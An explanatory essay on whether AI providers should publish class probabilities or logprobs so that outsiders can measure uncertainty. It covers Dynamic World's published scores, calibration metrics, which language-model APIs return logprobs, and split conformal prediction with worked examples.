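# Should Model Providers Publish Probability Outputs So That Others Can Measure Uncertainty?

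## What a probability output is and what it leaves unsaid

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by species, or patches of ground by what covers them. Most modern classifiers compute a number for every class and return the class with the highest number. The organisation that trains the model and releases its outputs (the provider) can publish all of these numbers, but providers often publish only the chosen class. People outside the organisation then cannot tell how close the second-highest number was to the highest.

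Some researchers want providers to publish probability outputs so that outsiders can work out how uncertain each answer is. These numbers look like probabilities, but much of the disagreement starts with whether they behave like them.

### From a satellite pixel to a label

Google and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, publish a global land-cover map called Dynamic World. A neural network assigns each 10-metre pixel in new Sentinel-2 satellite images to one of nine classes, such as water, trees, crops or built area (Brown, Brumby and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping*).

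Take a single pixel of dry shrubland in Texas. The last layer of a classifier like this one produces nine raw numbers, one per class, which engineers call logits. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, nothing guarantees that raw outputs are positive or that they add up to 1, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The usual remedy is the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

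Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. The order stays the same, so the class with the highest logit also gets the highest class probability. With invented logits for the Texas pixel, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
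| Shrub and scrub | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.482 |
| Crops | 3.9 | 49.4 | 0.436 |
| Grass | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.040 |
| Bare ground | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.024 |
| Trees | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Built area | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| Water, flooded vegetation, snow and ice (each) | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The final step keeps only the top row and discards the rest. The pixel's label is "shrub and scrub", which Dynamic World stores as the number 5. A pixel with a shrub score of 0.97 is also stored as 5. Someone who has only the labels can't tell the two pixels apart, or know that crops scored only a few points below shrub and scrub in the first.

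Such near-ties occur in real data. In a sample of arid Texas shrubland, Brown and colleagues found that the scores for crops and shrub both drifted towards 0.5, although nobody farms there. Small differences in the image can determine which label such a pixel gets, so someone who adds up cropland from the labels may count fields that do not exist. Dynamic World publishes all nine class probabilities with the label, so users can spot the problem.

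Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which can be informative. Adding 10 to every logit in the table leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two small photographs from a standard test set with 100 classes. The network classified the first correctly with a top score of 1.0. It misclassified the second with a top score of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The top scores were nearly equal, but a summary of the raw logits was 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second. Two photographs are weak evidence, but the same summary also tended to fall across the whole test set as the images got harder. A provider that publishes class probabilities therefore publishes most, but not quite all, of what the last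 layer produced.

### The same step in a language model

A language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary contains many thousands of them. At each step, softmax gives every token a probability of coming next, and the model selects one.

Developers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, called the logprob. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has a logprob of about −4.6. Logprobs are convenient because calculating the probability of a sentence means multiplying many small numbers, while logprobs can be added. According to Google's July 2025 developer guide, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, users could request the logprob of each chosen token and of its 1 to 20 most likely alternatives. This leaves out most of the vocabulary,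 but the omitted tokens usually matter little.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* applies them to sorting news articles into categories. The parallel with the pixel is close there because the token the model produces is the label, but it is looser in free text. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", giving each wording a low score even though the two answers agree. A logprob measures how likely a piece of text is, which is the same as how likely the answer is to be right only in special cases.

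### When a score of 0.9 means 90%

Scores are calibrated when they agree with frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the score of the prediction. Suppose a map contains 1,000 pixels with a top score of 0.9. Calibrated scores would mean that about 900 of those labels are right. A field team visits all 1,000 and finds that 700 are. At this level the map is overconfident by 0.2.

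Calibration is a relation between scores and true labels over some population of cases, so nobody can determine it from the scores alone. It can also differ between populations. For example, scores that match the observed frequencies in temperate forest may be badly off in Texas shrubland.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $n$ cases into $M$ bins by their top score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

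$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If the map also has 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.6, of which 580 are right, the gap there is 0.02. The ECE over both groups is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.02, or 0.11.

ECE is easy to compute but also fairly easy to misread. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine cases in five bins. With ten bins, the same cases and the same model give about 0.18. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the estimate as biased, usually upwards, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that it shrinks as the number of test cases grows, even when the model's calibration stays fixed. So for the same model, an agency with 200 labelled pixels will tend to report a higher ECE than a provider with 20,000. Because ECE is an average, it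 can also hide a large error in a small bin, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also checking the largest gap in any bin for risk-averse uses.

### Accuracy is something else

A model can be calibrated and still be useless. Pavlovic imagines a set of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with a score of 0.7. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because the score matches the share of cats in the set, but the score doesn't help anyone tell which pictures show cats.

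A model can also be accurate and badly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a 110-layer one on the same task of sorting photographs into 100 classes. The deeper network was right more often, but its average score was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average score roughly matched its accuracy. The researchers attribute the gap to training, which penalises a network more when it gives the true class a lower probability. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing its scores closer to 1. Those inflated scores carry over to new cases, where it makes more mistakes.

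*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image models of the time were among the best calibrated it tested. These models did not follow the apparent trend of the previous few years, in which better models produced worse probabilities. An outsider therefore can't judge how reliable a model's probabilities are from its accuracy or date, and someone has to check them against labelled cases.

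### Why researchers write "pseudo-probability"

Softmax outputs are never negative and add up to 1, as probabilities must, but they need not match observed frequencies. For this reason, *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) calls them pseudo-probabilities and discourages the common habit of calling the largest one the model's "confidence". Land & Carbon Lab, a programme of the World Resources Institute, similarly puts the word "probability" in quotation marks in its catalogue entry for the map, *Dynamic World* (2024), and advises users to keep only pixels whose top score passes a threshold.

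Dynamic World shows how a provider's choices affect the probabilities it publishes. To allow for annotators' mistakes, Brown and colleagues trained the network towards a score for the true class of about 0.82 where an expert had drawn the label and about 0.73 where a non-expert had, instead of 1. A score near 0.8 may therefore be close to the highest that training encouraged, and a user who reads it as a 20% chance of error is mistaking the effect of a training target for a measured error rate. Each score also estimates the probability that a class covers the pixel completely, so it is hard to say what frequency the scores should match when a pixel is half grass and half trees.

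"Pseudo" means that nobody has yet shown the scores to be well calibrated. Tests may show that they are, and even poorly calibrated scores may rank easy cases above hard ones.

### What a provider can release

Providers have more options than publishing scores or withholding them, and the two sides in arguments about disclosure often misunderstand each other because they have different options in mind.

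| Release | For the Texas pixel | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Shrub and scrub" | Use the answer, and measure overall accuracy given some true labels |
| Top score | 0.482 | Set aside low-scoring answers, and test the calibration of the top score |
| All scores | All nine class probabilities, or the logits | See which classes compete, and build their own uncertainty estimates |
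| Calibrated probabilities | Nine numbers, adjusted after training to match observed frequencies | Read the numbers as frequencies, on cases like those the provider used |
| Finished uncertainty estimate | "Shrub or crops", or a warning flag | Act on it without further statistics, at the level of caution the provider chose |
| Validation data | Similar pixels with expert labels, kept out of training | Check the provider's figures without collecting new cases |
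| Weights | The network itself | Run it on any image and compute all the scores |

The scores below the top one can also affect a decision. Pavlovic describes two models that give "no creature" the same top score for the same road scene. One puts most of the remaining probability on "person" and the other on "animal", and a self-driving car might need to react differently in the two cases. Gupta and colleagues note that a doctor may care most about the probability of an unlikely diagnosis, which the top score doesn't include.

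Someone with a model's weights can produce unlimited scores but still needs validation data, which supplies true labels to compare the scores with. For the Dynamic World map, Google released the training data and 409 test tiles, each with expert annotations and the model's scores. Most providers are unlikely to release as much.

### Who the third parties are

The third parties in this debate use or check a model's outputs without access to its training data or weights. A state agency may use a global map to find invasive trees in its own district. A hospital may run a pre-trained model bought from a supplier. An app developer may send questions to a language model and get only text back. An auditor may have to judge any of these systems from outside.

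They do usually have a modest number of labelled cases of their own. *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2024) maps pines, wattles and gums in a South African catchment using fewer than 1,500 labelled points, and describes such small local datasets as common. Hospitals have records of past patients, and *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* notes that a separate calibration dataset is enough to attach patient-level uncertainty to a model someone else trained. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) observes that developers rarely deploy a language model without first testing it on labelled examples from their own task. Auditors often have fewer labelled cases and may have to build a test set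 from scratch.

A few hundred labelled cases can be very useful for measuring a model's uncertainty if they come with the model's scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses about 500 in its introductory example of conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen rate. The paper treats softmax outputs as a rough measure of uncertainty that may be badly wrong, and uses the labelled cases to correct for this.

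That possibility is behind the proposal in dispute. Singh and colleagues ask providers to release probability outputs, "or at least uncalibrated pseudo-probabilities", so that others can apply conformal prediction without the provider's help and without seeing the training data or the inside of the model. Should providers do it? Four positions are on the table:

- Providers should publish the raw scores, calibrated or not, because users with labelled cases can do the rest.
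- Providers should publish calibrated probabilities or finished uncertainty estimates, because most users will take a raw score of 0.9 at its word.
- Providers should withhold the scores, because competitors and attackers can use them to learn about the model.
- Providers should disclose in part, for instance by releasing a few top scores to everyone or the full set to approved users.

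## Which products publish their scores and which have stopped

Google publishes every class probability behind its Dynamic World map, but its Gemini 3 language models return no logprobs. Other providers are also inconsistent. An outsider's access to scores can depend on the product, the model version or a single setting in the request.

### Dynamic World

A Dynamic World image has ten layers, called bands. Nine hold the class probabilities, which sum to 1 at each pixel, and the tenth holds the label.

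Google adds images continuously instead of issuing one map a year. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over each place every two to five days, and Google's system maps each new scene unless its metadata lists cloud cover above 35%. In the scenes it maps, it blanks out pixels that look cloudy or shadowed. In 2022 Brown and colleagues reported about 12,000 scenes a day, roughly half of which passed the cloud-cover limit. The archive goes back to June 2015.

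In the number formats that Brown and colleagues list, a pixel's nine scores take up 72 bytes before compression and its label takes up one. A full scene of about 100 by 100 kilometres has 100 million pixels, so its scores take up 7.2 gigabytes and its labels 0.1 gigabytes. Google hosts the images on Earth Engine, its cloud platform for satellite data, so users can work with the scores there without downloading them.

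The frequent images let users follow the scores over time, which makes the scores more useful. Brown and colleagues tracked one pixel of deciduous forest in Massachusetts. Its label was "snow and ice" on 21 February and "trees" on 6 June. On 13 March, the score for shrub and scrub rose because the trees had no leaves yet. The map shows what a pixel looks like on a given day, so someone who wants to know whether the place is a forest has to combine results from many days.

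Google deliberately supplies no standard annual map and leaves users to make their own. Brown and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over a season or setting a threshold that suits the task. A University of Maryland group used 950 sampled locations to check one map made by averaging, and found that averaging didn't remove the model's classification errors. Accuracy was generally higher for stable classes such as water and trees, and much lower for crops, grass, shrub and several others.

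People usually quote Dynamic World's accuracy as 73.8%, the share of pixels in the main comparison on which the map's label matched the label experts had given. Three experts separately annotated each of 409 image tiles that the team had kept out of training. The comparison uses only the pixels where every expert who gave a label chose the same one, about 68 million of the 106 million in the tiles.

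That number depends heavily on which pixels are counted. On pixels that all three experts labelled the same way, the map matched them 88.4% of the time. It matched 94.3% of the pixels that the experts called water, but only 44.7% of their shrub and 33.8% of their grass. The non-expert annotators who labelled most of the training tiles had trouble with the same classes. They found just 22.4% of the experts' grass, although they matched the experts on 77.8% of pixels overall.

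The team drew the tiles in equal numbers from each type of natural region, so 73.8% isn't the share of the world's land that the map labels correctly. The comparison also took only the top class at each pixel and ignored how high its score was, so it doesn't show how often a label with a score of 0.8 is right. Outsiders can work this out because Google released the tiles with the scores attached. Singh and colleagues used them to fit and test conformal prediction.

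Google has also archived the trained network with example code for running it, so an outsider could produce the scores without Google's help after preparing the satellite images and masking the clouds. The argument for publishing scores is mainly about providers that keep their networks private, which makes Dynamic World a slightly awkward test of it.

### Other public maps

Singh and colleagues reviewed the datasets in Earth Engine's main catalogue and in a second, user-maintained one, with a cut-off of November 2023. Of the 243 datasets they assessed, 89 came from machine learning. The studies behind 20 of those 89 (22.5%) had quantified uncertainty.

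This count covers studies that measured uncertainty by any method, so it doesn't give the share of products that publish scores. It may also slightly overstate how common such measurement is, because the reviewers searched the main catalogue for datasets using terms such as "machine learning", "uncertainty" and "confidence interval", which is more likely to miss datasets whose makers never mention uncertainty.

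Outsiders mostly couldn't repeat the 20 studies' methods from published scores. For maps of classes, the usual method was to train several models and see how much their scores varied, which only someone who can train the models can do. For maps of quantities, such as tree height, the usual method was quantile regression, which predicts a low and a high value for each pixel. Singh and colleagues point out that these ranges frequently contain the true value less often than they should. Only two of the studies, one on the SoilGrids 2.0 soil maps and one on a map of tree canopy height, even partly checked the quality of their uncertainty figures.

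Some other large products release scores with their labels. Brown and colleagues say this is increasingly common in land-cover mapping and cite LCMAP, an annual map of the contiguous United States with 30-metre pixels, which attaches confidence values to its classes.

Dynamic World itself relies on another provider's published scores. Sentinel-2 Cloud Probability, a public dataset on Earth Engine, gives a cloud score for each pixel. Brown and colleagues flag the pixels that pass a threshold of 65%, then apply two more tests to avoid discarding bright ground that looks like cloud. The scores let them choose their own threshold, which a ready-made cloud mask would have fixed. Their choice works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as cloudier pixels tend to score higher.

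### OpenAI's reasoning models

Language-model providers release scores through an API, which a developer's software uses to send requests and receive answers. A provider can suddenly stop returning scores, whereas a user who has downloaded a published map keeps the file.

OpenAI's API lets developers request the log probabilities (logprobs) of up to 20 alternatives at each token, and developers have used this with models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI stopped offering this with its reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. According to a poster in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no reasoning model had offered logprobs since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

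The developer who started that thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. After switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove the request for logprobs, and asked whether anyone knew another way to score confidence.

OpenAI later restored some of this access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that GPT-5.2 supports logprobs only when its reasoning effort setting is "none", which was the default for that model. Requesting logprobs returned an error at any higher setting in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, and at every setting in GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. OpenAI suggested that developers instead adjust the depth of reasoning, the wordiness or the length of the answer, none of which measures uncertainty. It also recommended GPT-5 mini as a replacement for GPT-4.1 mini, so developers who switched lost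 the scores that the older model provided.

Even the permitted requests didn't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tested four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five top scores at each step. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one, and requests for more ended in a server error. A later test got 20 scores from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These look like faults, since OpenAI's API has a separate message for requests it refuses. But for someone sorting documents into six categories, the effect was much the same as a policy of releasing only the top score.

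The GPT-6 models follow a similar rule. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprob requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for more complex work, lack it and so can't return logprobs. The default has also shifted to medium effort in GPT-6.1 Terra, so developers have to turn reasoning off to see any logprobs.

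OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). According to the software directory TrustList's entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the API rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none". If the GPT-6 rule still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra returns no logprobs either.

OpenAI still provides the scores for some current models, but only for answers given without reasoning. Those scores are of limited use to a developer who wants the reasoned answer, because the model may answer the same question differently once it reasons.

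### A probability as a separate service

OpenAI sells probabilities in another form through its Decisions API, which it made generally available on 22 October 2026. The API takes questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists routing requests and classifying inputs as typical uses. Developers can ask for the probability that a condition is true, a choice among listed options, or a rating on a scale they define.

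During the service's public beta, the programmer Simon Willison sent it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals. It returned a probability of 0.0 (*llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026). A softmax can't produce exactly zero, so the service either rounds its numbers or calculates them in some other way. Rounding would matter to anyone looking for rare events, because a one-in-a-thousand case and a one-in-a-million case could both come back as 0.0.

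Early customers use the service much as advocates of published scores would hope. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an executive at Box, a document-storage company, who describes sending "lower-confidence cases to reviewers". In Box's own evaluation, on only 30 insurance certificates, the service was as accurate as OpenAI's general-purpose API and about five times faster. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses the service to score the risk of commands that AI agents write.

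The Decisions API doesn't replace logprobs for most purposes. OpenAI built it with GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models, so in a case like Datadog's the score reflects Luna's assessment of the command, not how uncertain the agent was when it wrote the command. A developer who wants to read 0.8 as "right 80% of the time" still has to test that against labelled cases.

### Gemini

In July 2025, Google was advertising logprobs for Gemini to developers. But users of the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews later found that requests that had worked the day before now failed, with a message that the model did not support logprobs. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user guessed that the models were about to leave preview and hoped the feature would return.

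Logprobs support had not returned by late August 2026. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing scores were a bug or a decision. The reply was that this was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models", with no reason given. J_Kvt had tried both of Google's APIs and could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the loss on 2.5 that a user reported in the earlier thread may have been temporary. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

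There is little doubt about what the Gemini 3 models did, because the error message came from Google's own system and users hit the same limit on several models. A forum reply is weak evidence of a company's policy, however.

### Everyone else

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest count of endpoints that return logprobs. The researchers used OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Each endpoint there is one model served by one provider, so the same model can have several. They sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints and got a proper response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23% of the 710.

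The 164 included every available model from Elon Musk's xAI, several OpenAI models including the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral. Chauvin and colleagues don't name Anthropic's Claude among their examples, but they don't give a full list. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned 5 alternatives per token, xAI returned 8, and the other hosts returned 20.

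The 23% figure gives little-used and popular endpoints equal weight, and it predates the Gemini 3 change. It also understates outsiders' access to scores for open-weight models. If a host doesn't return scores for Llama, a user can switch to another host, or download the weights and compute all the scores. Users of a closed model have no such alternative when its provider stops returning scores.

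| Model | Logprobs through the API |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| o1-preview, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning can't be turned off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user in 2026 |
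| Gemini 3.X | No |
| xAI's models | Yes in 2025, 8 alternatives per token |
| Open-weight models | Depends on the host, or unlimited for users who run the weights |

### Scores that change without notice

The scores in a map are fixed once Google has published the image, but an API can return different scores for the same prompt. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks and got slightly different logprobs each time. One cause is that providers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Another is that providers spread requests over different machines.

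These small fluctuations can hide a larger change, such as a provider quietly replacing the model with a compressed version. To separate the two, Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. They collect the logprobs of the first output token many times in each of two periods, average them for each candidate token, and calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

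where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared in the responses, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average logprobs in the two periods. Random fluctuations largely cancel out in the averages, so a large $S$ suggests that something systematic has changed. The API returns only the top few tokens, and a token can drop off that list in some responses. The researchers then fill the gap with the lowest logprob on the list, since the missing value can't be higher.

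They ran this test on 189 endpoints for more than four months, sending one request an hour and comparing each day's responses with the next day's. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when $S$ was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three of these changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the weights are public. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

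Outsiders can't be certain what happened in those 37 cases. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A developer who uses a few hundred labelled cases to set a threshold for trusting scores may therefore be applying it to a different model a month later.

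## The case for publishing scores even when they are uncalibrated

A developer with a few hundred labelled cases can work out how far to trust a provider's scores, even if the scores are uncalibrated. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason to publish them. They make this argument in one sentence near the end of a paper on satellite maps, but the method behind it has a short proof. The method applies equally to a language model that picks its answer from a fixed list.

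### What Singh and colleagues ask for

Providers usually validate a map before they release it, but years later a land manager may need to know how reliable it is in one valley after a drought. Singh and colleagues argue that users need uncertainty estimates for their own place and time, and that published scores would let them produce these by conformal prediction. Uncalibrated scores are enough for this, so providers would only have to publish numbers that their models have already computed.

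The argument depends on three premises:

- The provider publishes a score for every class, and all the scores come from the same model.
- The user has some cases with true labels that the provider didn't use in training.
- Those cases resemble the new ones that the user wants to judge.

None of the paper's three case studies fully tests this arrangement, in which a user takes a provider's scores and calibrates them with independently collected labels. For Dynamic World, the team used Google's published scores, but also Google's labelled tiles. For invasive trees in South Africa and tree height across Africa, the team trained its own models.

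Singh and colleagues also point out that providers often tidy a map after the model has run, for instance by relabelling isolated pixels to match their neighbours, but leave the scores unchanged. The scores then describe an earlier, worse map than the one released, so the user's prediction sets are larger than they need to be.

They suggest that for products with plenty of labelled data, the provider could publish ready-made thresholds so that users could skip the calibration step. But a threshold computed from a worldwide sample gives the promised coverage only on average over the world, so coverage in the valley could be lower.

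### How split conformal prediction works

Researchers call the method "split" because the user keeps some labelled cases out of the training data and uses them only for calibration. When a provider publishes scores, it has already trained and run the model, so the user has four steps left.

1. The user looks up the published class probabilities for $n$ labelled pixels and gives each pixel a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability of its true class:

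$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the pixel and $y_i$ its true class. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability.

2. The user picks a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ nonconformity scores from low to high, and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $\hat{q}$. The brackets mean rounding up.

3. For each new pixel, the prediction set contains every class whose nonconformity score would be at or below the threshold, or equivalently every class with a high enough probability:

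$$C(x) = \{\, y : p_y(x) \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

4. The user checks the result on labelled pixels held back for the purpose, by counting how often the sets contain the true class and how many classes they contain on average.

Suppose a district office has 19 labelled pixels and tolerates 10% error. It looks up the scores, subtracts the probability of each true class from one, and sorts the results:

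0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.40, 0.46, 0.52, 0.58, **0.65**, 0.81

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.65. The office therefore keeps every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. If the model gives a new pixel probabilities of 0.48 for crops, 0.40 for shrub and 0.12 for grass, the pixel's set is {crops, shrub}. If it gives shrub a probability of 0.97, the set is {shrub}.

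Singh and colleagues state the inclusion rule backwards. They write that the set includes classes whose nonconformity score is at or above the threshold, which for the new pixel would exclude crops and shrub and keep grass. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because their next sentence has the direction right and the reversed rule could hardly have produced the coverage of about 90% that they report. But anyone who codes the rule as written will get the wrong prediction sets.

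No set in this district can hold more than two classes, because three probabilities of 0.35 would add up to more than 1. A pixel scored 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15 gets an empty set. Singh and colleagues read an empty set as a sign that the pixel is very unlike the training data. That may often be true, but an ordinary pixel will also get an empty set if its scores are spread over four classes like this.

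*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) introduced the version of the method that Singh and colleagues use, and it gives two ways to repair empty sets. The user can fill in the model's top class, which is quick but hides the ambiguity. Alternatively, the user can gradually lower the probability cut-offs, adding as few classes as possible, until every case has at least one label.

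### Why the sets contain the true class 90% of the time

The proof assumes only exchangeability. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) informally defines this to mean that, for any collection of values, every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from one population are exchangeable.

Each of the 19 labelled pixels has a nonconformity score for its true class. So does a new pixel whose true class nobody has looked up yet, although the office can't compute that score. If the 20 pixels are exchangeable, the new pixel's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20.

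The prediction set contains the true class exactly when the new pixel's score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 18th smallest of the other 19. That happens when the new pixel ranks 18th or lower among the 20. The chance is 18 in 20, or 90%. For any number of pixels and any error rate, the same reasoning gives

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

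as long as no two scores are equal. Ties can only push the coverage up. Without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates add, coverage also can't exceed $1-\alpha$ by more than $1/(n+1)$, so the method doesn't reach its target by being wildly cautious.

By this formula, the method needs only nine labeled pixels for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With eight pixels and an allowed error of 10%, the position is 9, which is past the end of the list, so the only safe set is all the classes.

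These minimums are a bit misleading, though, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn, and it has drawn only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of long-run coverage for a single calibration set. For 19 pixels it is Beta(18, 2), so about one office in ten has true coverage below 81%. With 500 pixels, the lowest tenth have coverage below about 88%.

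Singh and colleagues recommend other versions of conformal prediction when labels are scarce, because these make better use of each label. But those versions require retraining the model many times, which outsiders can't do. Outsiders with few labels therefore have to use the version that uses them less efficiently.

The 90% also describes the procedure as a whole, not any single pixel. Shafer and Vovk compare a probability to an offer to bet. Before seeing a pixel's scores, the office could fairly offer 9 to 1 that the set will contain the truth. Once it has seen the set, it may want to withdraw the offer, since an empty set is certainly wrong and a set of all nine classes is certainly right. Singh and colleagues overlook this when they suggest sending crews to pixels whose set contains only pine, reasoning that pine is there with 90% probability. The guarantee is an average over all pixels,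 so sets with a single label could be right more or less than 90% of the time.

### Why the scores don't have to be calibrated

The proof used only the ranks of the scores, so it holds whatever the scores mean. Suppose a provider published the square of every class probability by mistake. The numbers would no longer add up to 1, and nobody could read them as frequencies. But the office's cut-off would move from 0.35 to 0.1225, and the same classes would pass it. Any distortion that keeps all the scores in the same order, across pixels as well as within them, leaves the selected classes unchanged.

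The most common way to recalibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. This keeps the order of the classes within each pixel, but *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) points out that it can change the order between pixels. Suppose one pixel has scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.52 followed by four classes at 0.12. At a temperature of 2, the first pixel's top score becomes 0.47 and the second's becomes 0.34, so the second pixel no longer has the higher top score. A cut-off of 0.35 would then keep the first pixel's top class and drop the second's. A provider that recalibrates before publishing can therefore give its users different sets.

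In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) compared prediction sets built from the raw scores of six image classifiers with sets built from recalibrated scores. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the comparison over 100 random choices of calibration cases. They tested both the simple score used above and an adaptive score, which adds up class probabilities from the highest down until it reaches the class in question.

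| Image set and network | Accuracy | Simple score, raw | Simple score, recalibrated | Adaptive score, raw | Adaptive score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 78.3% | 1.95 | 1.92 | 6.34 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 2.73 | 2.76 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 80.9% | 1.62 | 1.57 | 5.31 | 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 76.1% | 2.13 | 2.06 | 4.26 | 6.51 |
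| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.6% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The last four columns give the average number of classes in a set. Coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the target in every case, with or without recalibration. With the simple score, recalibration barely changed the size of the sets. (The averages below 1 come from empty sets: those networks are right about 95% of the time, so a method that aims for 90% leaves some cases without a label.)

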